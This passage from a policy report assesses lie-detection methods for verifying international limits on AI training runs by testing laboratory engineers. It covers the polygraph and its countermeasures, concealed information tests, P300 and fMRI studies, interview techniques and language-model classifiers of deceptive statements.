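All these figures come from people untrained in countermeasures, which are anything a person does to make a deception test give the wrong result. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) studied 120 people from the general community, 20 of them innocent and 100 guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty people in either a physical or a mental countermeasure. An examiner then tested everyone using the methods used in real examinations. About half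 of the trained people beat the test, and both types of countermeasure worked equally well. Neither observation nor instruments reliably detected the countermeasures.

Recognition tests are also vulnerable to countermeasures. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* describes a mock-crime experiment in which 40 people could earn money by appearing truthful. Training in a physical countermeasure reduced the test's accuracy, and training in a mental one reduced it less.

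The training in these experiments was very short, according to the National Research Council, so longer preparation might work better. But most of the evidence for large effects comes from Honts and his collaborators, and other researchers have found only weak effects for some mental countermeasures. All the experiments used mock crimes, with little at stake for either side. An experienced examiner with a real suspect might notice more.

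There is little field data on countermeasures. Grubin said that the British programme finds signs of them in about 5% of its tests of sex offenders, and in many more of its tests of terrorist offenders. But examiners are least likely to notice the countermeasures that succeed.

Honts and colleagues argue that people's ability to distort their results is no reason to abandon the polygraph, because they can do the same on personality and IQ tests. This argument is reasonable for ordinary police work. It is weaker for verifying limits on AI development, because an intelligence service could help people prepare for the polygraph.

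### If a state trains its staff

The National Research Council found no research on people with both a strong motive to beat the test and extensive training, and considered this perhaps the most important gap in the literature. It asked US agencies for classified studies, but the requests turned up none. It expected foreign intelligence services to look for ways to get their agents through the test.

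A state hiding a training run would have several advantages over the volunteers in the 1994 experiment. It could buy polygraphs, hire examiners and let its insiders rehearse for months, with feedback after each attempt. Such expertise also exists outside the West. Shapovalov (2025), a history of Soviet polygraph work, describes efforts to copy or adapt Western techniques. The state would probably know the test format in advance, because its own diplomats would have negotiated it. It could also move anyone who kept failing in rehearsal to a job that inspectors were unlikely to ask about.

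Training only the insiders would be risky, since the trainers would learn who they were. The state might instead train the whole laboratory and say it was helping nervous employees cope with an unfair test. Inspectors could then no longer treat signs of countermeasures as evidence of guilt. American agencies sometimes treat suspected countermeasures as a failed test, but under an agreement that rule could incriminate most of the staff. Some innocent people would also do worse, because countermeasures can make a truthful person look deceptive.

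If trained insiders beat the polygraph only as often as the 1994 volunteers did, inspectors would catch about half of them. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 20 insiders, about 10 would fail the test instead of 16. About 240 truthful people would also fail if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The polygraph can also be useful because people believe it works. Grubin reported that about two-thirds of sex offenders who fail the test go on to disclose something that explains the result. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests may prompt admissions, but found no evidence that they do so better than a fake machine that people think is real. Engineers who had beaten a polygraph while rehearsing would have little reason to fear one.

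### What an AI inspector could ask

An inspector might ask an engineer, "Do you know of an undeclared training run?" This is closer to a question about a specific event than most security screening questions are, because it concerns one kind of act, and a large training run is hard to forget. Inspectors could also make it the only issue in the test, as Grubin recommends, and collect more responses to it.

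The question is still vague in three places. An engineer may know of a run without knowing whether managers declared it. "Training run" might or might not include further training of an existing model. And "know of" could include having heard a rumour. A truthful engineer with doubts on any of these points might react strongly and fail the test.

An insider might also pass without using any countermeasure, because a lie detector can at best reveal that people are saying something they believe to be false. If managers told the staff at a secret site that the government had declared their work, they could sincerely deny the violation.

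Inspectors could reduce the vagueness by asking only about runs above 10^24 operations at sites missing from a list that the engineer has read. But not every employee would know the size of a run. The research is also difficult to apply because it mostly tested people about things they had done themselves. An insider may only have heard about the run from a colleague, and it is unclear whether secondhand knowledge would produce as strong a response.

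Comparison questions would also be hard to choose. They would have to worry an honest engineer more than an accusation of breaking an international agreement, possibly with officials from the engineer's own government waiting outside. "Have you ever broken a rule at work?" seems unlikely to do that. The rigged demonstration with cards would be hard to defend in a treaty negotiation.

In one alternative, the directed-lie test, the examiner tells people to lie in answer to the comparison questions, for example by denying that they have ever broken a traffic law. Two governments could agree on such questions in advance, and nobody would have to deceive the engineer. In the experiments that Honts and colleagues pooled, directed-lie tests were about as accurate as the usual kind, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.65. Critics object that explaining these questions makes the test's logic clearer and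 the test easier to beat.

The evidence from tests about known events would apply more directly if inspectors already had a lead. Suppose satellite images and power records point to a training run in a particular building in March. Inspectors could ask the engineer, "Did you work on a training run in that building in March?", and the engineer would know exactly what they meant. But an insider who worked on a different secret run, in another building, could truthfully answer "no".

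## Recognition tests and brain imaging

Truthful people can fail the usual polygraph test because an accusation is upsetting whether or not it is true. The concealed information test does not require an accusation, because the examiner uses the polygraph's sensors or recordings of brain activity to check whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved would know.

### Five place names

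Suppose an intelligence source tells inspectors that a state has hidden a data centre outside a small town called Norvale. The inspectors want to know whether an engineer at the state's main AI laboratory knows about it. If they followed the procedure of the Japanese police, as described by Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019), in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, the test would go like this:

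1. The examiner asks what the engineer knows about undeclared sites. The test goes ahead only if the engineer claims not to know where one is.
2. The examiner shows the engineer five town names, Arlow, Besden, Norvale, Quenby and Torrin, and asks whether any of them means something to them. If the engineer grew up in Torrin, the examiner replaces it.
3. With the sensors attached, the examiner asks whether the data centre is in Arlow, then Besden, and so on, leaving 20 to 30 seconds between names.
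4. The examiner goes through the list three to five times in different orders, and compares the responses to Norvale with the responses to the other towns.

Someone who recognises the name Norvale will typically sweat more, breathe less deeply and have a slower heart rate on hearing it. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, attributes this mainly to the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything that stands out as significant. That doesn't fully explain the slower heart rate, which can last 15 seconds when an orienting response should last about five, so people may also be holding back a reaction. But this is still a better theory than the one behind the comparison question test. An engineer who has never heard of the site has no reason to respond more to Norvale than to Quenby, so the other towns are a proper control.

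Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, used a map to run this kind of test. They told some of their 81 participants where a fictional terrorist attack would take place, then showed everyone a dot moving across the map. When the dot passed the target, informed participants sweated more and their breathing changed, while uninformed participants showed neither response.

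### The chance of failing by luck

An engineer who knows nothing still has to respond most strongly to one of the five names, and one time in five it will be Norvale. Inspectors therefore need several questions about different details, such as the month when construction began or the project's code name. For *n* questions with five possible answers each, the chance that an uninformed person responds most strongly to the right answer on exactly *k* of them is

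C(*n*, *k*) × (1/5)^*k* × (4/5)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. With five questions, the chance of doing so on all five is 1 in 3,125.

The table applies this formula to the earlier example of a laboratory with 20 insiders and 980 other staff, assuming for illustration that an insider responds most strongly to the right answer on 70% of questions.

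| Right answer draws the strongest response on | Chance for an uninformed person | Uninformed people flagged | Insiders flagged | Share of flagged people who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 5 questions | 0.03% | 0.3 | 3 | 91% |
| at least 4 | 0.7% | 7 | 11 | 62% |
| at least 3 | 5.8% | 57 | 17 | 23% |

Even the loosest of these rules does much better than the polygraph, which flagged 16 insiders and about 241 truthful people in the same laboratory. Inspectors also know in advance how likely an innocent person is to be flagged by chance. As Ben-Shakhar points out, this depends only on the number of questions and answers, provided that innocent people have not learned the details.

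Asking several different questions works better than repeating one. If Quenby matters to an engineer for some private reason, it will matter every time the question is repeated. Matsuda and colleagues cite an analysis in which twelve different questions, asked once each, distinguished informed from uninformed people much better than one question asked twelve times.

### Accuracy in the laboratory and in police work

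One pooled analysis of laboratory experiments, which Matsuda and colleagues cite, found that the test missed 19.4% of informed people and wrongly flagged 4.1% of uninformed people. At these error rates, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is an insider by about 20, compared with 3.2 in the polygraph example. Inspectors who tested all 1,000 staff would flag 16 insiders and 40 other people, so 29% of those flagged would be insiders.

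A later pooled analysis found lower accuracy, with indices of 0.85 for the skin response, 0.77 for breathing and 0.74 for heart rate. The error rates in the previous paragraph correspond to an index of about 0.97, if scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier. Some of the gap may arise because examiners combine several sensors, which is usually more accurate than using the best one alone. But with an index of 0.85 and the same 4.1% false-alarm rate, the inspectors would flag only about 8 of the 20 insiders.

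Japan is the only country whose police routinely use the concealed information test. About 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year, and they no longer use the comparison question test. They work for police forensic laboratories and are not investigators, according to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*. They normally ask four to seven questions and interpret each one separately, because a suspect who recognises the time and place of a theft but not where the stolen item had been might only have driven the car.

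Japanese examiners do well in experiments. In one described by Matsuda and colleagues, 36 examiners read the charts of 152 people without knowing which 80 had committed a mock crime. They called about a fifth of the cases inconclusive. In the rest, they correctly identified 86% of the guilty people and cleared 94.5% of the innocent ones.

When Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research in 2012, he knew of only two studies of how accurate recognition tests are with real suspects, both of criminal cases in Israel. The tests wrongly flagged only 2% and 5% of innocent people, but missed 42% and 20% of guilty people. The Israeli police asked only around two questions per test, and asked them straight after a comparison question test, which may have dulled people's responses. A better-run test might miss fewer guilty people. Field researchers also have trouble establishing who was guilty, for the same reasons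 as with the polygraph.

Some evidence suggests that laboratory results also apply to people under pressure. Two experiments that put people under more stress during the test found no effect on its accuracy, and people who are more motivated to avoid detection generally respond more strongly to the right item. But about a quarter of people show no usable skin response, so examiners have to rely on the weaker measures for them.

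### What inspectors must know and innocent staff must not

Inspectors need to know several details of the violation before they can write the questions. Police often lack such details about a crime. Ben-Shakhar cites an estimate that the FBI could have used the test in only 13% of its polygraph cases, assuming that a test needs at least four questions. Ben-Shakhar doubts that the problem is so severe, since the Japanese police conduct thousands of these tests a year.

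Inspectors verifying an AI agreement who know that the data centre is in Norvale would learn more by going there than by testing the staff. A test would be useful mainly if the inspected state blocked a challenge inspection, or if the inspectors wanted to find out which staff knew about the site, so as to interview them. (Inspectors who do not know the location can test a group and look for a name that many members respond to.) The test would also reveal what the inspectors suspect. An insider who saw Norvale on the list could tell the state, which might empty the building before anyone visited, so it would be wise to inspect the site first and test the staff afterwards.

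The insider must also have learned the detail and still remember it. People tested one or two weeks after a mock crime had forgotten some peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, but still responded to central ones. An engineer who had worked in Norvale for months would hardly forget the town, but one who only logged in to the computers there remotely may never have learned where they were.

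Recognition tests also require that innocent people not know the detail. In two experiments, innocent participants who had learned the details of a mock crime responded like guilty ones when tested immediately. After a delay they responded less, because they had forgotten more. Some researchers have tried asking about actions ("Did you steal a ring?") instead of facts ("Was it a ring?"), so that only guilty people are lying when they answer no. In one experiment this lowered the false alarm rate among informed innocent people, but only to 50%, and in another it made no difference.

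Police can try to keep a murder weapon out of the newspapers, but an inspecting state has much less control over what engineers hear, because the inspected government talks to them every day. Once either government mentions Norvale in public, inspectors can no longer use the question about it.

Secondhand knowledge is a smaller problem for arms inspectors than for the police. When the police are looking for a thief, someone who only heard about the theft is a false alarm, but inspectors want to find anyone who knows of the violation, including an engineer who heard about the site from a colleague. A recognition test could catch this engineer, while asking whether they had worked there would not. The test still could not show that the engineer knew the site was undeclared.

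### The P300 brain wave

Examiners can also test for recognition by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The P300 is a rise in voltage that occurs roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something that matters to them. In the Norvale test, the town names would appear on a screen, and the examiner would compare the average P300 for Norvale with the average for the other towns. The names can be shown faster than in a skin-response test, and the P300 fades less with repetition.

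The most recent pooled analysis is by Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*. They combined 54 experimental results and found an average effect size of 1.59, meaning that the averages for informed and uninformed people were 1.59 standard deviations apart. They convert an effect size *d* into an accuracy index with the formula

accuracy index = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*. The result is an index of about 0.87, close to that of the polygraph in laboratory studies.

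The average combines two kinds of experiment whose results differed greatly. The effect size was 1.95 (an index of 0.92) when people tried to hide personal details such as their own name or birthday, and 1.11 (an index of 0.78) when they tried to hide details of a mock crime. A secret data centre seems more like a mock crime than like one's own name, although an engineer who had spent a year there might recognise the town almost as readily as their home address. The difference was no longer significant once Knappe and colleagues also accounted for countermeasures and test procedure, so the type of secret may not fully explain it.

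Results also vary a lot between experiments. By one estimate, a new experiment could plausibly find an effect size from 0.31 to 2.87, which corresponds to an index between 0.59 and 0.98. Most experiments tested between 10 and 20 informed people, typically healthy university students, and none took place in the field.

In many of the experiments, researchers compared informed participants only with simulated innocent ones, whose scores came from a random number generator. This is a serious weakness in judging the risk of false accusations, because real innocent people may recognize a test item for an unrelated reason, such as having an aunt in a place the test mentions, and random scores don't account for that.

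Countermeasures can defeat the original version of the P300 test. In an experiment by Mertens and Allen that Knappe and colleagues include, the test caught 47% of informed people who used no countermeasures, but only 11% to 27% in the three groups that used them. A newer version, the complex trial protocol, appears much more resistant. It separates the moment when the person sees the name from a second, unrelated task. In one experiment it caught all 12 people who used countermeasures. But J. Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory, which developed the protocol, ran many of the experiments that support it, and Ben-Shakhar wanted other laboratories to repeat them.

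### What an MRI scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow. When part of the brain works harder, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it. Oxygen slightly changes the blood's magnetic properties, so a scanner that images the whole brain every few seconds can detect the difference.

*Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012) explains how researchers use blood flow in the brain to study deception. The scanner measures only relative changes, so researchers must compare two conditions. To study colour vision, for example, they might show people white squares and black squares of the same size, subtract one set of scans from the other, and attribute the remaining difference to colour. To study deception, they subtract scans taken during truthful answers from scans taken during lies.

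The subtraction isolates lying only if the two conditions differ in no other way. Unlike with squares, this is hard to arrange with lies, because a liar may also be suppressing the true answer, remembering what happened, worrying about getting caught or calculating the gains. Any of these could affect blood flow. Some researchers avoid the problem by using the scanner for a recognition test. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* distinguishes this use, which looks for familiarity, from looking for a conflict between truth and lie.

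### From averages to verdicts

The early MRI studies of deception averaged scans from many people. They mostly found that parts of the prefrontal cortex, which is at the front of the brain and helps with planning and self-control, were more active when people lied. But an average difference may be too small or too inconsistent to show whether a particular person is lying. For example, prefrontal activity might be higher during lies in seven people out of ten and lower in the other three, and the average could still go up.

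To judge whether one person is lying, researchers usually train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns distinguish scans labelled "lie" from scans labelled "truth". They then test it on scans from someone it was not trained on. Langleben and Moriarty report that such methods told lies from truths in individual people with 76% to 90% accuracy under controlled conditions.

Most of these experiments compared a person's lies with the same person's truthful answers. An inspector has a harder task, because many of the people tested will not be lying. Kozel and colleagues (2009), whose work Langleben and Moriarty describe, included such people. They first asked 36 participants to pretend to steal a watch or a ring, and correctly classified 25 of them. Those 25 then committed another mock crime, and the test correctly identified all of them again. But it cleared only 5 of the 15 people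 who had committed no crime. At the laboratory with 20 insiders, a test that failed two-thirds of truthful people would flag about 650 innocent staff. Even if it also flagged every insider, only 3% of those flagged would be insiders.

Experimental lies may also differ from real ones. In most studies the researchers told people when to lie, so the scans may show the effort of following an instruction. Some researchers have let participants choose when to lie. In other studies, one member of the research team secretly told participants to deceive the rest, so that they were trying to deceive someone who didn't know about the instruction. Participants in both kinds of study had little to lose, while an engineer hiding a secret project could lose their job or their freedom.

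### Countermeasures in the scanner

One hope for MRI was that people would find it harder to control their brain activity than their breathing. Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011), in *Lying in the Scanner*, examined this with a recognition test. They detected deception in every participant when there were no countermeasures, but accuracy fell to 33% when participants used covert countermeasures they had learned for the experiment. Even the average difference between deceptive and honest responses, which had been robust, disappeared.

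Hsu, Ganis and Italian collaborators (2019) later studied purely mental countermeasures. According to the University of Plymouth, where Hsu and Ganis worked, participants saw a secret digit inside an envelope and tried to conceal it while being scanned. The researchers taught 20 people two mental techniques, which made the test about 20% less accurate. The effect was much smaller than in the 2011 experiment, but an examiner has no obvious way to see that someone is using a mental technique. The researchers concluded that future work needs to find a way to detect these techniques.

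To rehearse its insiders for such a test, a state would need a scanner and people who could interpret the results.

### MRI against the polygraph

In *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection*, Langleben, Hakun and colleagues (2016) compared the two methods on the same 28 healthy young adults. Each participant secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8, pocketed the note and denied having written any number they were asked about. They took both tests two hours apart, some starting with the polygraph and others with MRI. Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, then tried to identify each person's number from the charts. Three brain-imaging specialists did the same from the scans after 15 minutes of training. None of them knew the right answers, and a guess had a one in six chance of being right.

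By majority vote, the MRI specialists identified 24 of the 28 numbers and the polygraph examiners identified 20. Langleben and colleagues report that an individual MRI specialist was 24% more likely to find the number than an individual polygraph examiner, a statistically significant difference. But this calculation uses three ratings for each participant, and the experts mostly agreed with each other. If each participant is counted once, using the published individual results, exactly one panel was right in 10 cases, the MRI panel in 7 and the polygraph panel in 3. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

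The more interesting result for inspectors is that when both panels chose the same number, as they did for 17 people, it was always right. Inspectors would want a second test like this because it seems to make different mistakes from the first. But the evidence is thin, because the published results include only one person about whom both panels reached a wrong majority verdict, and the panels happened to choose different wrong numbers. If they had chosen the same one, their shared answer would have been right for 17 of 18 people. An earlier study that recorded skin responses inside the scanner found no benefit from combining them with the brain imaging.

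Every participant was hiding a number, so the experiment could not measure how often either method would flag someone with nothing to hide. The participants also had no particular reason to fear detection, which Langleben and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured MRI. The funders included No Lie MRI, a company set up to sell MRI lie detection, though according to the paper the funders played no part in the study.

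### Deception or selfishness

Even when a classifier separates lies from truths, it may be responding to something that usually accompanies lying. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested this by scanning 33 people as they played a game for money. In each round the player saw two ways of dividing a sum, one better for the player and one better for a partner. The player could send the partner a message, and the partner then had to choose between the two divisions without seeing the amounts.

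In the deception game, the message was a claim of fact, such as that option A would earn the partner more money. A player who wanted the larger share had to lie. In the control game, the player only stated a preference for one of the options, and so could be just as selfish without saying anything false. The players chose for themselves whether to lie, which is an improvement on most earlier experiments.

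The researchers trained a classifier on the deception game. Given an average scan of a new person's lies and another of their truthful messages, it correctly identified which was which 78.8% of the time. In the control game, where nobody was lying, the same classifier identified the selfish choices 69.7% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy on lies. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from choices that were selfish but honest.

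Lee and colleagues then adjusted the classifier so that it could no longer predict selfishness in the control game. It could still separate lies from truths in single rounds, with an accuracy index of 0.56, almost the same as before. It could also separate lies from honest selfishness, with an index of 0.53. Some brain regions, including one involved in vision, were no longer informative after the adjustment, but others in the frontal lobes still were. At least in this game, then, some brain activity seems to go with deception and not just with selfishness. But an index of 0.53 is too close to chance to be useful to an inspector.

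The original classifier would be a particularly bad tool for inspectors because it could mistake self-interest for deception. An engineer who truthfully denies knowing of a secret training run is also serving their own interests and those of their employer and government, so the classifier could flag the answer as a lie. The adjusted classifier corrects for self-interest, but it may also confuse other things with deception, such as fear or divided loyalty, and these would need their own control games.

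### Whether trials could settle the error rates

Langleben and Moriarty accept that MRI lie detection is not ready for use, but argue that the remaining uncertainty is a reason to run proper trials, similar to those drug companies run before selling a medicine, rather than give up. Researchers would mix a few liars with many honest people, vary the stakes, and include people of different ages and states of health. Each study might need only 30 to 100 participants. The whole programme would involve hundreds of people and cost millions of dollars, less than a typical late-stage drug trial. Langleben and Moriarty want governments to pay because the companies selling the technology are too small to fund it.

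Langleben and Moriarty also argue that brain scans could be used to detect lies before anyone finds the brain's "lie centre". The polygraph's defenders argue similarly that aspirin was useful before anyone knew how it worked. The argument is stronger for brain scans because trials would measure how often the scanner was wrong. But the selfishness experiment weakens it. If a classifier partly detects self-interest, its false-alarm rate will depend on how much honest people stand to gain from their answers, and a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong in another. Langleben and Moriarty themselves ask whether a single error rate is meaningful or whether each kind of test needs its own.

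Such trials had not taken place by 2016, when Langleben and colleagues still called them the next step. Because of low base rates, Langleben and Moriarty doubt that any lie detector will ever be suitable for screening large groups. They see more promise in cases where there is already reason to suspect someone.

Inspectors would need a reason to prefer an MRI scanner to cheaper sensors. In the few MRI recognition studies that Ben-Shakhar reviewed, scans identified about 86% of the people who had the knowledge being tested and wrongly flagged about 8% of those who did not. He judged this to be roughly as good as brain waves, or as skin, breathing and heart measurements combined. Polygraph sensors are also portable enough to fit in a suitcase, while an MRI scanner fills a room and is unsafe for some people. Trials could show whether MRI has an advantage that justifies these drawbacks.

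## Interviews and automated analysis of speech and behaviour

An interviewer who knows what to ask can work without a scanner or sensors. Inspectors would want to talk to engineers anyway to understand what a laboratory does, and they might hope that an experienced interviewer would also notice a lie.

### What people notice without help

Research gives little support to this hope. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Professionals are often no better than chance, according to Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*.

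These figures amount to a sensitivity of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, so an interviewer's suspicion multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.2. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 20 insiders among 1,000 staff, interviewers would suspect about 9 insiders and 382 truthful people. Only 2.4% of the suspects would be insiders, compared with 2% of the whole staff.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few clear signs. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying. On average, liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, and told less convincing stories, but many of the signs had little or no connection with lying. *What Have We Learned About Cues to Deception?* (Luke, MacGiolla and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 50 active researchers in the field. The only point on which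 more than 80% agreed was that avoiding someone's gaze is not generally a sign of lying.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations and concluded that people detect lies poorly mainly because the signs are faint. If they are right, teaching inspectors to watch more carefully will not help much, and inspectors would do better to ask questions that liars and truthful people answer differently.

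### Making the interview harder for a liar

One way to do this relies on the effort of lying. In Day's *The simple questions that can expose any liar, according to psychologists* (2026), the psychologist Sharon Leal explains that someone telling a high-stakes lie has to remember a practised story, suppress the truth, control their own behaviour and watch whether the listener believes them. Interviewers who use the "cognitive approach" add to this load, hoping that a liar will struggle sooner than a truthful person. An interview with an engineer might go like this:

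1. The interviewer asks for an ordinary account of the past month's work and does not interrupt.
2. The interviewer makes the task harder, for example by asking for the same events in reverse order.
3. The interviewer encourages the engineer to say more. A truthful person can draw on memory, but a liar has to invent something or stay vague.
4. The interviewer asks for something the engineer is unlikely to have rehearsed, such as a sketch of the office showing where each colleague sat.
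5. The interviewer judges the answers by their detail and consistency, and ignores how nervous the engineer looks.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled the research on these techniques and found an accuracy of 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter reanalysed the same data in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (2018) and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the first analysis mixed human judgements with statistical classification, that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

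A further analysis, *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020), looked only at human observers and found an average accuracy of 60%. Correcting for publication bias (the tendency of successful experiments to get published) lowered this to 55%, with a margin of error that included chance. Observers who knew which signs to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. So the last step on the list seems to matter at least as much as the questions before it.

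*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes further evidence from earlier experiments in which ordinary people rated only how detailed a statement was. Their ratings separated lies from truths 65% to 70% of the time, while direct judgements of honesty were right 50% to 52% of the time. An inspector should still plan for accuracy below 76%, because Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias, large differences between studies and a lack of research on countermeasures.

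### Asking for details that inspectors can check

Details are more useful when an inspector can check them. An engineer who says "I reviewed the code with Lena on 4 March and she approved it that afternoon" has named a witness and pointed to a computer record, whereas "I mostly did maintenance" gives the inspector nothing to check. Liars need details to sound convincing, but checkable details could expose them, so in theory they prefer details that can't be checked.

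Psychologists call the method based on this idea the verifiability approach. The interviewer tells the engineer that inspectors may check the answers, asks for a full account, and counts the details that involve named people, witnesses, cameras or records. Mentioning the possible checks at the start improves accuracy, according to *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*.

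*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 results and found that truthful people gave more checkable details than liars, with an effect size of 0.49. The formula used earlier for brain waves converts this to an accuracy index of 0.64. Loconte and colleagues estimate that the approach classifies about 60% of statements correctly. The difference was smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as an engineer hiding a violation would.

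These figures come from counting the details without checking any of them. Inspectors with access to records can check whether Lena approved the code on 4 March. They are then testing whether the account is true rather than looking for signs of lying.

### Holding back evidence

Inspectors who already have evidence have to decide when to reveal it. Suppose they know that an engineer travelled to a suspected site. If they say so at the start, the engineer can build an innocent story around the trip. Interviewers who use evidence strategically first ask the engineer for an open-ended account. They then ask about every innocent explanation they can think of, without revealing what they know. They reveal the evidence, often one piece at a time, only after the engineer has committed to an account.

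*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty people contradicted the evidence more often than innocent people did. Late or gradual disclosure produced more contradictions from guilty people than early disclosure did. But the review found signs that small studies had exaggerated some of these effects, and recommended considerable caution about their size.

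Real interviews are also less predictable than experiments, so *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police trainers, recommends that interviewers learn to adapt the method and not simply follow a protocol. Pär Anders Granhag, who helped develop a recent version of the method, says in BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar, according to the new science* that an interviewer is on the way to catching a lie if the person's story changes as the evidence comes out.

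Like checking details, this method finds contradictions between an account and the evidence, so it will miss a lie about something that left no trace and may flag an honest mistake about a date. But a contradiction is much more useful than an interviewer's impression that an engineer seemed evasive, because inspectors can show it to other governments and the inspected state can answer it by producing a better record.

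### One engineer's account of March

Suppose inspectors suspect that a laboratory carried out a forbidden training run in March. The declared data centre's job logs show that one engineer started jobs every working day except between 10 and 21 March. Travel records show that the engineer took a train on 10 March to Norvale, the town from the earlier example. The inspectors have arranged to interview the engineer and a colleague from the same team at the same time, in separate rooms.

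When the inspector asks about March, the engineer describes spending the month at the laboratory, testing a declared model with the colleague. The inspector asks whether the engineer took leave, was ill, travelled or worked on anything else, and the engineer says no to each. The inspector then mentions the gap in the logs. The engineer says they spent those two weeks writing a report, which could be true, since writing doesn't require running computing jobs. When the inspector produces the travel record, the engineer says they were visiting a cousin. In the next room, the colleague has just said that the engineer was away for two weeks "on the other project".

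The inspectors now know that the engineer's first account was wrong, but not whether there was a forbidden training run. The engineer might have been at a job interview with a competitor, having an affair, or working on a secret defence project that the agreement allows. The colleague's remark is probably more valuable than the contradiction, because it gives the inspectors something new to ask about.

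This method could be much less accurate than it looks, because innocent people may lie for private reasons. Under the error rates assumed earlier, comparing people's accounts with records would implicate three-quarters of insiders and 1% of innocent people. Inspectors who checked all 1,000 staff would then implicate 15 insiders and about 10 innocent people. But if one innocent person in ten has something embarrassing or confidential to hide about the month, they would implicate 98 innocent people along with the 15 insiders, and only 13% of the suspects would be insiders.

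The engineer and the colleague could also agree on a story beforehand. *Applying the verifiability approach to deception detection in alibi witness situations* studied pairs of people who said they had completed a task together. When each wrote a separate statement, truthful pairs gave more checkable details showing that they had been together than lying pairs did. This might expose a story that two colleagues made up over lunch. It is less likely to expose one that managers prepared for the whole team, with altered logs to match. (Whether inspectors can trust the logs is a question for compute-based verification.)

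### Software that reads statements

Interviewing the thousands of technical staff at a large AI company would take a long time, but software could analyse every transcript. Text classifiers learn from statements labelled true or false, much as brain-scan classifiers learn from labelled scans.

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this research and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers, whose average accuracy was 74.4%. If a classifier with that accuracy had the same error rate for insiders and truthful staff, it would flag about 15 of the 20 insiders in the laboratory, along with 251 truthful staff. About 6% of the people flagged would be insiders, roughly the same as with the polygraph.

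Accuracy is likely to be lower in practice. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, and 42% were about fake reviews. Researchers tested only a quarter of the classifiers on separate data, which lowered measured accuracy by almost five percentage points on average. Estimated accuracy was only 62% (uncertainty range 45% to 76%) in offline experiments, which are closer to an inspector's interview than online reviews are.

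Trained people who score statements by hand also reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy at detecting lies from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%. This conclusion may be premature, because their literature search ended in March 2025 and missed the current generation of language models. Most of the language models they did include had been asked for a verdict without being trained for the task.

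Results on one database suggest that automated lie detection could improve quickly. The database contains statements by 80 people, each of whom described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once falsely. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was right 56% of the time when given the transcripts and a few worked examples. In August 2026 the blogger Philosophy bear (2026), in *Lie detection and language models*, reported accuracy of up to 94% on the same database with current models when they were given enough information.

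An accuracy of 94% would be far better than anything else in this field. If the software were equally accurate for liars and truthful people, it would flag 19 of the 20 insiders and about 59 truthful people, so nearly a quarter of the people flagged would be insiders. But the people in the database were lying about their feelings towards an acquaintance, with little at stake, and they had to talk at some length. An engineer who denies knowing about a secret training run may just say "no", which gives the software almost nothing to analyse.

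It is also unclear whether success with one kind of lie carries over to another. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a claim and recorded whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim, even if the claim was true. Classifiers and language models that had done well on older datasets performed close to chance on these texts, in both German and English. The language models labelled most texts honest and tended to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty.

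Newer models may do better on these texts, but confusing accuracy with honesty matters for inspectors, because a model that checks facts might misclassify an engineer as lying when they sincerely repeat a false government declaration.

Coached speakers are another problem. Kleinberg and colleagues found that deliberate rewording can reduce a classifier's accuracy to about chance, as did Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*.

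### Voices and faces

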